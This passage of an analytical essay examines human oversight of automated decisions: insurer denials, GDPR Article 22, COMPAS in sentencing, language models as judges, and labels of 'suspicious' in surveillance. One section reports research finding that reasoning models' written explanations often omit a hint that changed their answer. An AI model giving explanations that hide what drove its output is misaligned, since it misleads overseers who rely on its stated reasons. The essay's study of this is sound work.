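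A fixed budget creates a worse problem, which better wording cannot solve. A public rehabilitation clinic might have 100 places and 150 suitable applicants. Software ranks them and grants places to the top 100. The other 50 applications go to a doctor, who can only explain that the clinic is full. The software has therefore settled all 150 cases without issuing a denial. Donated livers present the same problem, because offering one to a patient leaves another waiting.

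A health insurer can usually pay one more claim without taking money from another patient, although premiums may rise later. The test therefore works quite well for insurers. It fails when accepting one applicant means turning away another, because a machine that approves applications is then also refusing people.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This applies to approvals as well as refusals. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has given explicit consent. People affected by such decisions can generally ask for human intervention, give their own view and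 challenge the outcome. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use health data, and a contract alone is not enough.

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch Data Protection Authority's draft guide to what human reviewers need, cites official European guidelines that bar organisations from avoiding Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". An organisation therefore cannot escape the article by paying someone to click "confirm". If Cigna's doctors worked as their former colleagues described, their signatures would almost certainly count as a token gesture, and the refusals as solely automated.

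Cases are harder when one company calculates a score and another uses it. A German woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked the credit agency SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA gave her only a general account of its method and said its customers made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A document from the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, explains that this holds even if a human makes the final decision. Otherwise the woman could have been left without protection, since the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA could deny having decided anything.

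Under the judgment, a score can count as a decision even when the bank has the formal power to decide, but whether it does depends on how the bank uses it. Suppose two banks buy the same score. One refuses nearly everyone below 90, while staff at the other read applicants' bank statements and often lend to people who score 80. The score counts as a decision at the first bank but only as advice at the second, although SCHUFA did the same work for both.

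"Drawing strongly" would also be too broad as a general test of delegation. Doctors draw strongly on an accurate blood test, but few people would say that the laboratory machine chose the treatment. To tell whether a doctor is using evidence well or just deferring to a machine, we need to know whether the doctor would notice a reason to disagree and act on it. This can be hard to prove, as Dutch officials have found. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax service, reports the data protection authority's concern that there was not always meaningful human intervention after software had selected people, or that the service could not yet demonstrate it.

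### What makes review real

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its draft on meaningful human intervention in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* dates the final version to July. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, addressed a similar subject that September in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Together, the two documents suggest five conditions for real review: time, information, competence, authority to disagree, and no penalty for disagreeing.

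The Dutch draft sets no minimum time for review, because the time needed depends on the decision. One second may be enough to see that a photograph shows a person driving, but not to judge whether the driver has broken the law. A Cigna doctor could confirm in a second that a code was missing from a list, but could not judge in that time whether a particular patient needed a test.

Extra time helps reviewers little unless they also have information that the software lacked. In one of the Dutch examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late, and a reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment. A reviewer who saw only the clock-in times would have no basis for correcting the algorithm. The draft therefore recommends letting reviewers consider other factors and, where appropriate, contact the person affected, although requesting more information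 can be a burden.

*Competence* includes understanding both the subject and the software, and an explanation from the software does not replace either. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When the software gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly worse treatments. The Dutch authority asks whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, and suggests having them do so regularly.

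Reviewers can have the formal authority to change a decision but be afraid to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers could change the result but rarely did. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. According to the handbook, the system would record every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check and that staff would have to explain themselves.

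It is difficult to remove every penalty without also removing accountability. If reviewers face no consequences for even very bad decisions, some will stop trying. The Dutch authority wants organisations to check the quality of reviews without punishing reviewers for a mistake. Organisations should also avoid penalising reviewers only when they disagree with the software. A reviewer who must write a page to overrule the software but can accept its answer with one click has a reason to agree, even if her manager is fair.

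A reviewer could meet all five conditions and still refuse care that patients need, because she wants to save her employer money. The EDPS therefore adds a condition it calls "fitting intentions". It cites a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and often put their company's interests first.

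This condition is particularly important for insurers, which usually save money when they refuse a claim. Medicare's trial creates the same incentive, because it pays the technology companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for their performance on other measures. A licensed clinician must recommend each refusal, but the companies earn more when she does. Medicare could weaken this incentive by paying a flat fee per review, although the companies would then have less reason to look for waste.

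Outsiders can check some of these conditions by counting how often reviewers disagree with the software, but the count is hard to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That could mean the system was nearly always right or that the officers had stopped thinking. The Dutch draft suggests a better check, slipping deliberately wrong outputs into the reviewers' work. If a regulator planted 100 plainly mistaken refusals among an insurer's claims and the insurer's doctors signed 97 of them, the regulator would have strong evidence that the review was a formality, whatever the doctors' usual rate of disagreement. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into luggage X-rays to keep screeners alert.

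### Green's objection and the case for appeals

Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do more harm than good. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, because they struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm's output is and when to override it. The policies therefore create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty or unjust system on the assumption that a human will catch its errors, then blame that human for the errors she misses.

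The Dutch authority reports a similar warning from Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, that human intervention can act as a sticking plaster on a process already broken. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring a government agency, before it uses an algorithm, to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan and approve or reject it.

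Cigna is a private company, but its case fits Green's argument closely. Many states already required a doctor's review, and a former official who helped conceive PXDX said that Cigna's lawyers had approved the system. The doctors' signatures may have made the denials easier to defend than openly automatic ones. They also put individual doctors' names on letters produced by a system that other people had designed.

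Green's evidence is stronger against relying on reviewers than against having them. Patients would gain nothing if Cigna kept the same list and dropped the signatures. His proposal also allows oversight that has been shown to work, so a regulator could demand proof that the software is accurate and also require a doctor to review its refusals. The risk is that legislators who require review may feel they have dealt with the problem and never ask for the proof.

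Human review is more useful on appeal, because the formula for human overrides supports reviewing cases that someone has reason to doubt. Patients who appeal can also often supply facts that the software lacked. Van Terheyden won only when someone outside Cigna read his records, so appeals should go to a person who gains nothing from a refusal.

An appeal helps only people who make one. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX refusal, and a former executive said that many would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than go through the trouble of appealing. A 91-year-old with a broken leg may be unable to appeal, and a reversal after seven months is little use to someone who needs a nursing bed immediately. A law could require insurers to keep paying for care that has already begun until an urgent appeal is decided. This would cost insurers money when the refusal was justified,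 but they could reduce that cost by deciding appeals quickly.

Appeals also provide evidence about the software, if regulators account for the people who don't appeal. To correct for this, a regulator could send a random sample of unchallenged refusals to independent doctors each month. The EDPS warns that sampling finds mistakes only after they have done harm and can miss errors affecting small groups. But if the doctors reversed 300 of 1,000 sampled refusals, the regulator would know that about 30% of unchallenged refusals were wrong by the doctors' standard. It could then suspend the software, which a doctor reviewing individual claims has no power to do.

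## Criminal sentencing and the right to a human decision

A doctor who reviews an insurer's refusals checks decisions that software has largely made. Many people want criminal courts to go further and have a human make the decision in the first place. Lawyers discuss this as a *right to a human decision*, the legal form of the human-decision-maker test. In one of the cases they cite most often, the judge was human but also had a risk score to consult.

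### The score in Eric Loomis's file

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them at sentencing (*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016).

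The judge also received a background report with results from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS draws on a defendant's criminal file and an interview, compares him with a group of similar people, and scores from one to ten the risk that he will offend before trial, offend again at all, and offend again violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison, but the prosecutor cited them as factors in the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision, and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

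Loomis argued that using the scores had denied him due process. He said he could not check their accuracy because Northpointe kept its method secret, that they described a group rather than him, and that they took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It pointed out that Loomis could check the 21 answers about his criminal history in the report, such as his 12 previous arrests, even if he couldn't see how COMPAS weighted them. It accepted group data as one source of information among several, and thought that ignoring sex would make the predictions less accurate for both men and women.

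The court was still uneasy about the program. Nobody had finished testing COMPAS on people in Wisconsin. ProPublica had found that black defendants in one Florida county were far more likely than white ones to get a wrongly high score, though Northpointe disputed the analysis. The state's own guidance said that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision would score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The court therefore let judges keep using COMPAS under four conditions:

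- They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone.
- They may not use them to decide how severe the sentence is.
- They may use them in deciding whether an offender would be safe in the community, but not as the determining factor.
- They must give other reasons that support the sentence independently.

Every report that includes the scores must carry written warnings about the program's secrecy, its reliance on group data and its other known weaknesses.

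The first and third conditions are hard to reconcile. When a defendant will get either probation or prison, a judge who decides whether he would be safe in the community has largely decided whether to imprison him. The judge later said he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight. He may have been right, but people are bad at judging what they would have thought without information they have already seen. The chief justice added that judges may "consider" the scores but not "rely" on them, a distinction that depends on the same unobservable fact. Justice Shirley Abrahamson's proposal would be easier to enforce. She wanted judges to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of any such tool on the record, and complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and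 got few answers.

One of the court's reasons for the limits would still apply however much the program improved. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), notes that judges have to consider both the punishment an offence calls for and the risk the offender poses. A forecast helps only with the risk. Even a perfect prediction that Loomis would steal another car would not show how much punishment he deserved for the one he had already taken.

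### Who takes the final decision

*Loomis* limits how a judge may use a score but does not expressly say that the judge must be human. European law is more explicit. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help courts research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Such systems must meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but not replace them, and that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". The preamble guides how courts interpret the Act but does not create duties by itself, and the Act's list of banned practices does not include machine judgments.

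The idea of a right to a human decision is older than the Act and has spread well beyond Europe. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, traces it to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing any decision appraising human conduct on automated profiling. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the United States and others as endorsing some version of it, usually a right to have a human with final authority review important automated decisions.

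The Wisconsin court allowed the software, but in one respect its rule is more demanding than the European preamble's requirement that a human make the "final decision." A judge who adopts the software's proposed sentence without comment meets the wording of the preamble, but she would break the Wisconsin rule because she has no independent reasons for the sentence.

### What a human judge is supposed to add

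The case for a human judge is that a convicted person is owed three things: a hearing by someone who can understand their situation, an explanation of the sentence, and a decision for which someone takes personal responsibility. The first two might not always require a human, since software could conceivably take in a defendant's story and explain its decision. The third is the best candidate for a reason never to delegate sentencing, however capable software becomes.

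In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka borrows the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of *recognition respect*, which we owe people simply because they are moral agents. When a court sends someone to prison for life, she argues, this respect requires that a person who understands what the sentence means for that particular life endorse and communicate it. A machine cannot do this, even if it always picks the sentence an expert judge would have picked. A judge who merely reports the machine's answer does not do it either. Susienka thinks the duty is especially strong for judges and doctors, because their roles already give them obligations to the individuals they judge or treat.

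She also thinks that delegating the decision harms the people who delegate it. Judges who impose punishments themselves keep having to ask whether the law is just. If software applied the law for them, they and the public could gradually stop asking, and lose the habit of moral judgement and their sense of responsibility for the punishments.

A judge's distress at imposing a six-year sentence does not shorten it, so it may be unclear how that distress helps the prisoner. Susienka would reply that the prisoner has a claim to be treated as someone whose fate matters, in addition to any claim about the sentence's length. Her second argument gives a more practical answer, because a judge who is troubled by a cruel law may protest, resign or look for a lawful way around it. Many human judges have enforced cruel laws without doing any of these, so this is more a reason for hope than a guarantee.

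The dignity argument is stronger against machine sentencing than against autonomous weapons. Critics of the argument against autonomous weapons could point out that gunners have never deliberated about each person they killed. Courts, however, already promise every defendant an individual hearing, so the case for banning machine sentencing would not imply that ordinary human sentencing is wrong too. It might imply that courts are wrong to deal with minor offences in a couple of minutes each, but many supporters of the right to a human decision would be happy to criticise those courts as well.

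Susienka is less convincing when she says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A judge who concludes that a man will probably fail on parole because he has failed five times before is also generalising from other people. If that were always disrespectful, human judges could hardly assess risk at all. The better objection is that a forecast should not settle what someone deserves. Brownsword, in *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, connects dignity with people's freedom to choose to do the right thing, and an offender who gets extra years for a predicted crime has not yet chosen whether to commit it.

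### A right to a better decision?

Huq considers and rejects four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning, and the wider effects on society. He first notes that people choose the goals and data of nearly every automated system, so humans are almost always involved to some extent. The right therefore adds something only if it requires human judgement after the machine has classified a particular person.

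Huq thinks machines will often make fewer mistakes than humans at tasks both can do. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that forecasts could cut reoffending among released defendants from 20% to 10%. Errors may still fall more heavily on one racial group, but switching to a less accurate human doesn't fix that. He also doubts that people have a right to take part for its own sake. Criminal defendants mostly speak through lawyers, which suggests to him that the law protects their choice of a representative more than their personal involvement. This inference seems too quick, because defendants who speak through a lawyer may still have a right to have a person listen.

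Huq proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that respects due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets this as a call for better decisions, whether by humans or machines, and suggests that the public may one day demand that AI make some government decisions.

But Huq makes an exception that is important for sentencing. He says that states should not use machines for ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements, or where there is no suitable quantity to predict. These limits look permanent for judgements of blame, although Huq calls them technical, which makes them sound temporary. Researchers can count how many people offended again within two years, but they cannot observe whether a thief deserved four years rather than three, so nobody can calibrate a machine to decide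 it. Huq does include the *predictive* side of bail and sentencing among the tasks that machines could plausibly do, so his view is close to the Wisconsin court's.

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) criticizes both sides of this debate. The title refers to Hercules, the ideal judge imagined by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Her argument depends on *normative uncertainty*, or uncertainty about what one ought to do rather than about the facts.

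Suppose a judge is choosing between a three-year sentence and a six-year one. She is 60% confident that courts may add years to protect the public, which would make six years slightly better. But she gives a 40% chance to the view that punishing people beyond what they deserve is a grave injustice, which would make six years terrible. She can reasonably choose three, because choosing six risks a much greater wrong. In her written opinion, she will probably defend three years on the merits, without saying that she thought six was more likely to be right and was hedging.

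People who want human judges often object that machines cannot accurately explain how they reached a decision. Cox replies that conscientious human judges often don't either, even when they have nothing to hide. So the demand for accurate explanations gives no reason to prefer human judges.

The same uncertainty undermines the claim that machines would decide better, because somebody has to define "better" before building the machine. If the designers in this example programmed the machine to follow the view they thought more likely, it would choose six years every time and give no weight to the 40% chance of doing something terrible. They could instead program in both views, but then they would have to decide in advance how much weight each gets for thousands of defendants, whereas a human judge can reconsider her weights when a new case makes her doubt them.

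### Language models as judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave an appeal in a war crimes case to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. In an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, 31 US federal judges had decided the same appeal. Versions of the case differed in whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and in whether the papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically, though only precedent should have mattered legally.

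Precedent had no detectable effect on the human judges, but the rate at which they upheld the lower court differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Their written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendants' characters. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, much as students had when they took the same test. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it behave more like the judges, but none worked.

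Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested the newer GPT-5 on a civil car-accident case that 61 federal judges had considered. The model always reached the result the researchers counted as legally correct, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

These results count against the claim that human judges apply the law carefully. They also bear on Susienka's argument, because a defendant who loses his appeal for being unlikeable has received little recognition. Langford (2020) argues that critics of automated judging should rely on evidence and weigh machine failures against human ones, and here the human failures look serious. However, the groups of judges were small, and they spent under an hour reading a file for an experiment rather than holding a real hearing.

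The experiments measured agreement with a legal answer that the researchers had fixed beforehand, which is only part of judging well. Precedents can be wrong, and a model that always followed them would have upheld racially segregated schools in 1953, a year before the US Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional. Most judges cannot overturn precedent, so this problem matters mainly for the highest courts. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, the legal scholar Tim Wu argues more generally that law has no measure of success as objective as accuracy in medical diagnosis.

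Neither experiment involved sentencing, where the results could have the opposite meaning. In an appeal on a point of law, a defendant's sympathetic qualities are a distraction. At sentencing, Wisconsin judges must consider the offender's character as well as the gravity of the offence and the need to protect the public. If a woman stole $2,000 to pay for her son's medicine, her motive arouses sympathy and also affects how much she is to blame. A model would be wrong to ignore it, and one that took it into account might be more useful than the formalist in the experiments. Researchers would still have no agreed sentence to compare with the model's.

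### Parking fines, bail, parole and sentencing

Hardly anyone thinks that a person must decide every parking fine, so the right to a human decision needs a boundary. Severity is the obvious candidate because it separates a $60 fine from bail, parole and sentencing decisions, which can all take away months or years of someone's freedom. Severity is a good reason to let people challenge a decision before a human, but it doesn't show that a human must make the decision. For example, tax software may correctly calculate that a business owes $100,000, which could ruin its owner, and few people would insist that an official do the sum by hand.

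A test based on discretion fits the tax case better, because calculating tax requires no judgment. It also explains why most parking fines are suitable for automation, since the only question is whether the car overstayed. If a driver overstayed because she was helping a man who had collapsed, someone has to decide whether to excuse her, but that can happen on appeal. However, a legislature can abolish discretion. If it made ten years the mandatory sentence for burglary, the judge would have no discretion over the sentence, and under this test a machine could pronounce it. Supporters of the right to a human decision would presumably find this worse than leaving the sentence to a judge's discretion.

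The most convincing test is whether a decision blames someone. A criminal sentence condemns a person on behalf of a community, so it matters who makes it, as it does with a vote or an apology. A machine could predict the sentence most judges would give without anyone having condemned the offender. This argument applies to mandatory sentences as much as to discretionary ones, but hardly to parking fines, which are closer to a charge for breaking a rule, or to tax bills.

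If only judgments of blame must be left to humans, a sufficiently accurate machine could jail someone who has not been convicted of anything, which is an uncomfortable result. A defendant awaiting trial is legally innocent, so a court that sets bail should predict whether he will return to court and whether he is dangerous, not condemn him. Parole falls between bail and sentencing. Much of the decision is prediction, because the sentence has already settled the blame, but a parole board may also have to judge whether a prisoner's remorse is sincere and whether he has served enough of his term for a terrible crime.

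People who are disturbed by automated bail decisions may mostly want safeguards that the other two considerations can justify. A defendant should be able to tell someone that the "unstable address" in his file is his sister's house, where he has lived for six years. To do that, he needs a prompt hearing before a human with the power to release him, which is a demanding form of the human-review test. The case for this hearing would be much weaker if the machine never made such mistakes, but the reason for having a human pronounce the sentence would not change.

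### Giving up the right

Susienka would not stop people from choosing an AI judge. Someone whose community has suffered years of biased sentencing might sensibly prefer one. The European right against solely automated decisions has a similar exception for explicit consent.

But a defendant who waives a human judge may not be choosing freely. Suppose he is in jail, the next human judge is available in four months, and a machine could sentence him tomorrow, probably to the time he has already served. Almost anyone would choose the machine. The court could then employ fewer judges, and the wait for a human would grow. Plea bargaining already puts similar pressure on defendants to give up their trials. A fair waiver would at least require that a human judge be available just as soon, and that a defendant who dislikes the machine's sentence could ask for a human judge who may not increase it.

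Even a defendant who freely waives a human decision can give up only his own objections, such as his claim to recognition. He cannot consent for the public, which Susienka thinks is harmed by handing over its judgements. American federal courts treat juries similarly, allowing a defendant to give up a jury trial only if the prosecution and the judge agree. If sentencing is special because it assigns blame, waiver is even harder to justify, because a defendant's agreement does not turn a machine's output into a community's condemnation. He could more easily waive a human decision about bail, where nobody is supposed to be condemning him.

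## Cameras that label people suspicious and the ban on machine evaluation

The best argument for human sentencing reserves only judgements of blame for people. Scott Robbins, a computer scientist turned ethicist, thinks people should make all evaluations and machines should only describe. Under his rule, a camera in a station may report that a man is loitering, but not that he is suspicious.

The no-machine-evaluation test classifies outputs, whereas most of the other tests classify tasks or arrangements. It allows a machine to watch a platform if the software's reports are of a permitted kind. In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), Robbins argues that we should decide whether a machine ought to produce an output at all before working out how people can control the machine, and that attempts to secure meaningful human control have skipped this first step.

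### Descriptive, thick and thin terms

In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, Robbins (2020) divides the labels that software might attach to a picture into three kinds. *Descriptive* terms, such as "man", "black bag" and "inside", describe what is there. A *thin evaluative* term, such as "bad", expresses disapproval but gives almost no description of the person. *Thick evaluative* terms, such as "suspicious" and "dangerous", both describe and evaluate. Calling someone suspicious might mean that he is alone in a ski mask, loitering and biting his fingernails, and that this is bad.

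Thick terms such as "suspicious" cause most of the practical trouble because they sound like observations but also express a judgment. Robbins gives the example of residents in a white neighbourhood who keep calling the police about a "suspicious" black man. The calls may force him to deal with the police, and they signal that people who look like him are unwelcome. If the residents' only reason is that he is black, they have misused the word and should answer for it. But if a machine applies the word, it also determines which facts justify the label, perhaps using patterns that nobody can interpret. Robbins would have the machine report "loitering" and "solitary", and let a person decide whether those descriptions justify the word "suspicious".

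### Four arguments for the ban

One of the four arguments in Robbins's 2025 paper is that nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates. In a 2021 interview with Delta, the news site of Delft University of Technology, Robbins suggested that "loitering" could mean staying within a two-metre area for more than two minutes. Anyone with the footage and a clock can check whether a person did that, but no similar check exists for "suspicious".

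Searching the people the camera flags would not show whether it was right to call them suspicious. Suppose a man tries the handles of several parked cars at three in the morning because he is drunk and has forgotten where he left his own. He is innocent, but an officer who found him suspicious made no mistake. Searches would test a prediction, such as "this man has stolen something", which is a different output from "this man is suspicious". Some predictions are hard to test too. Robbins (2021), in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, imagines software that reads social media posts to find people at risk of becoming radicalised. It might make fewer false accusations than human analysts, but he thinks it would be next to impossible to show this.

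I think this argument is right about accuracy, but we can learn more than it implies. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool after finding that it favoured men, and the company did not need to know which applicants were truly best to detect the bias. The argument also applies to police officers, since nobody can measure how accurately they judge who is suspicious. For decisions with fuzzy standards, Moor proposed examining the reasons behind them, so it matters a lot whether machines can give reasons.

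Another argument is that evaluating requires moral agency, which machines lack. A person who calls someone dangerous can be asked to defend the claim and blamed if it was careless. But this argument may count against machine descriptions as well as evaluations. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) extends to belief the responsibility gap that Robert Sparrow had earlier applied to weapons. It argues that if machines cannot be held responsible, this affects when their outputs can serve as reasons to believe something. That worry covers "he has a knife" as well as "he is dangerous". Robbins can answer that an officer can look at the footage, see the knife and take responsibility for the description herself. But then the difference between the two outputs is that she can check only one of them, which is the first argument again.

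Robbins also argues that machines should not be in a position to change our values. Suppose a camera learns to flag people in hooded coats, and officers who follow its alerts begin to notice hoods more often. Their stops then become training data for the next version. After a few years, "suspicious" partly means "hooded", although nobody proposed or argued for this. Moor's rule about basic values addresses the same danger. The danger is greatest when nobody can tell what the machine is responding to, so it would shrink if people could inspect and correct the machine's criteria.

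### Can a machine give its reasons?

The remaining argument is that we judge an evaluation by the reasons for it, and that contemporary AI cannot give those reasons. If a teacher fails an essay, we ask what was wrong with it, but a classifier that returns only "fail, 0.83" gives no reasons for us to assess.

Current language models can do much better than that. A model that can interpret video might write, "I flagged this man because he tried the doors of four parked cars." But this sentence may not describe what produced the flag. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested a similar problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer, then looked at cases in which the hint had changed the model's choice. On average, the hint appeared in the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet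 in 25% of these cases, and in that of DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from policing, but the study shows that a fluent explanation can leave out something that changed the model's answer.

This might not matter for a single decision. If the footage shows the man trying four car doors, the officer has a good reason to talk to him, whatever produced the alert. But it matters a great deal for who gets flagged. Suppose 40 people peer into parked cars in one month, half of them black and half white, and the model flags 18 of the black people and two of the white people. All 20 reports truthfully say that the person peered into cars, so an officer who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

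People's stated reasons can also differ from their real ones, as with the federal judges in the war crimes experiment, whose written reasons left out the defendant's character. Machines are easier to investigate in one way, because researchers can run the same case a thousand times and change only the suspect's skin colour. So the fourth argument is strong against systems that give no reasons, and fairly strong against trusting the reasons that current models give. But it would no longer hold if developers could show that a system's stated reasons were the ones that produced its decision.

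Robbins also replies in his thesis that a person can check a machine's explanation only if they already know which reasons are acceptable, and in that case a fixed procedure could apply those reasons without machine learning. This inference seems hasty, because a mathematics teacher can check a proof she could not have found, and an officer may recognise a good reason for concern that she would never have thought to list.

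### Raised arms at Willesden Green

From October 2022 to September 2023, Transport for London tested software on live camera footage at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London. Matt Burgess described the trial for WIRED in *London Underground Is Testing Real-Time AI Surveillance Tools to Spot Crime* (2024), using documents he obtained through a freedom of information request. The software issued more than 44,000 alerts about things such as wheelchairs, people too close to the platform edge, and possible fare dodging. About 19,000 of the alerts went to station staff in real time.

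The developers also wanted to detect aggressive behaviour, but had too few examples to train the software. They had it report raised arms instead, because people often raise their arms when they are aggressive. Robbins should approve of the change, since "aggressive" is a thick term and anyone can see whether a person's arms are up. But people also raise their arms to wave to a friend. Staff could confirm that the software detected raised arms very well and still not know whether it helped detect aggression.

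The software mistakenly reported children who followed their parents through the ticket gates as possible fare dodgers. It may have correctly detected two people going through on one ticket, but young children travel free. These findings come from Transport for London's own documents rather than an independent evaluation, so they are a poor guide to how often the alerts were wrong.

### Loitering and high blood pressure

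"Loitering" isn't neutral language, although Robbins told Delta that it is. A commuter who stands on a platform for ten minutes is waiting, but we say he is loitering if we think he has no good reason to be there. Some places have made loitering an offence. A Chicago ordinance defined it as remaining in one place "with no apparent purpose", and the US Supreme Court struck the ordinance down in 1999 as too vague. By Robbins's own definitions, "loitering" looks like a thick term.

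He could have the camera report "stationary for over two minutes" instead. This removes the insult, but two judgements remain. Somebody decided that standing still was worth reporting, although the same camera could have counted people who hold doors open. Somebody also chose two minutes over twenty, and the shorter limit will flag many more people who are resting, lost or homeless.

Medicine depends on judgements of this kind. A blood pressure of 134 over 84 is a measurement, but whether it counts as high depends on how doctors weigh the benefits of early treatment against its cost and side effects. In 2017 American guidelines lowered the threshold from 140 over 90 to 130 over 80. That change alone raised the share of American adults classed as having high blood pressure from about 32% to 46%. The autonomous eye-screening systems likewise look for "more than mild" disease, and people chose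 that threshold partly because of what happens to patients on either side of it.

If the test forbids every output that depends on a value judgement, it forbids eye screening, and so forbids far too much. Robbins could permit eye screening by arguing that people chose the threshold in advance and the machine only applies it. But then it is unclear why people could not also choose a threshold for "suspicious".

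### A police stop by points

Suppose a city's police write a points rule for stopping people in the street. The cameras output only descriptions, and a short program adds up the points. If a person reaches six points, the program sends the nearest patrol an instruction to stop them. At half past four on a January morning, two people are out: a nurse waiting for a bus with a scarf over her mouth, and a man trying car doors.

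| Report | Points | Nurse | Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the same two metres for over two minutes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Face covered | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Between midnight and 5 a.m. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 6 | 2 |

The patrol stops the nurse and ignores the man, although no step in the process evaluates her. The camera records where she is standing and what she is wearing, the program calculates a sum, and a message directs the officers to a location. Yet the result for her is the same as if the camera had labelled her suspicious. Anyone can therefore evade Robbins's ban by splitting a forbidden evaluation into permitted steps, so the test is under-inclusive.

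American law gives one reason to find the stop troubling. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches and seizures, and *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017) discusses a scholar's argument that a judge who applies it must compare explanations that imply guilt with those that imply innocence. On his view, a machine whose final output is a number cannot provide these explanations. The essay finds his reading of the amendment convincing. In the nurse's case, the innocent explanation is obvious to anyone who notices the bus stop, but the total of six does not show it.

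One response is to judge the whole system instead of its steps. Robbins takes this approach to driverless cars in his thesis. Each sensor and program in a car may be acceptable separately, but passengers experience the turns and the braking, so he says we should evaluate the car as a whole as well as its parts. Applied to the police, this approach extends the ban to the points rule. Unfortunately, it also seems to extend the ban to a speed camera that measures a car at 48 miles an hour in a 30 zone and automatically issues a fine. That system also turns a description into a verdict that someone did wrong, and most people accept it.

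Robbins could also insist on his original arrangement, in which a person receives the descriptions and draws the conclusion. An officer watching the footage would probably leave the nurse alone. But this adds a requirement about who decides, so the outcome would depend on the human-decision-maker test. Applying that test would also require a way to tell whether the officer had really decided, the problem the European court faced with credit scores.

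### The people who wrote the rule

The best reply is that people made the evaluation in the points rule. The police decided that a lone person standing still at night with a covered face is worth stopping, and the machine applied their decision. On this view, splitting the process is not a loophole, because the rule avoids all four of Robbins's objections. Inspectors can check whether the cameras report correctly. The people who wrote the rule are moral agents who can answer for it, and its standards change only if someone rewrites it. The considerations behind each stop are printed in a table, so a resident who objects to two points for a scarf in January knows which entry to dispute.

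This is a good reply, but it narrows Robbins's test considerably. The authors judged a type of person without anyone judging the nurse individually. If that is acceptable, the test allows automatic verdicts and only stops machines from inventing the standards behind them, which makes it similar to Moor's rule. People who object to a formula deciding whom the police stop will need a different test, even if they agree with everything Robbins says about the word "suspicious".

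The reply also depends on what counts as writing a rule. Suppose software studies 50,000 past stops and proposes the points, and a committee reads the four lines and approves them. The committee has arguably made the evaluation its own, because it can understand and defend each line. If the software instead proposes 60,000 weights and the committee approves them after seeing a chart of the results, its members could hardly say why the nurse scored six. Yet people chose the training data and the goal in both cases, so the maker of an opaque "suspicious person" detector could also claim that humans made the evaluation.

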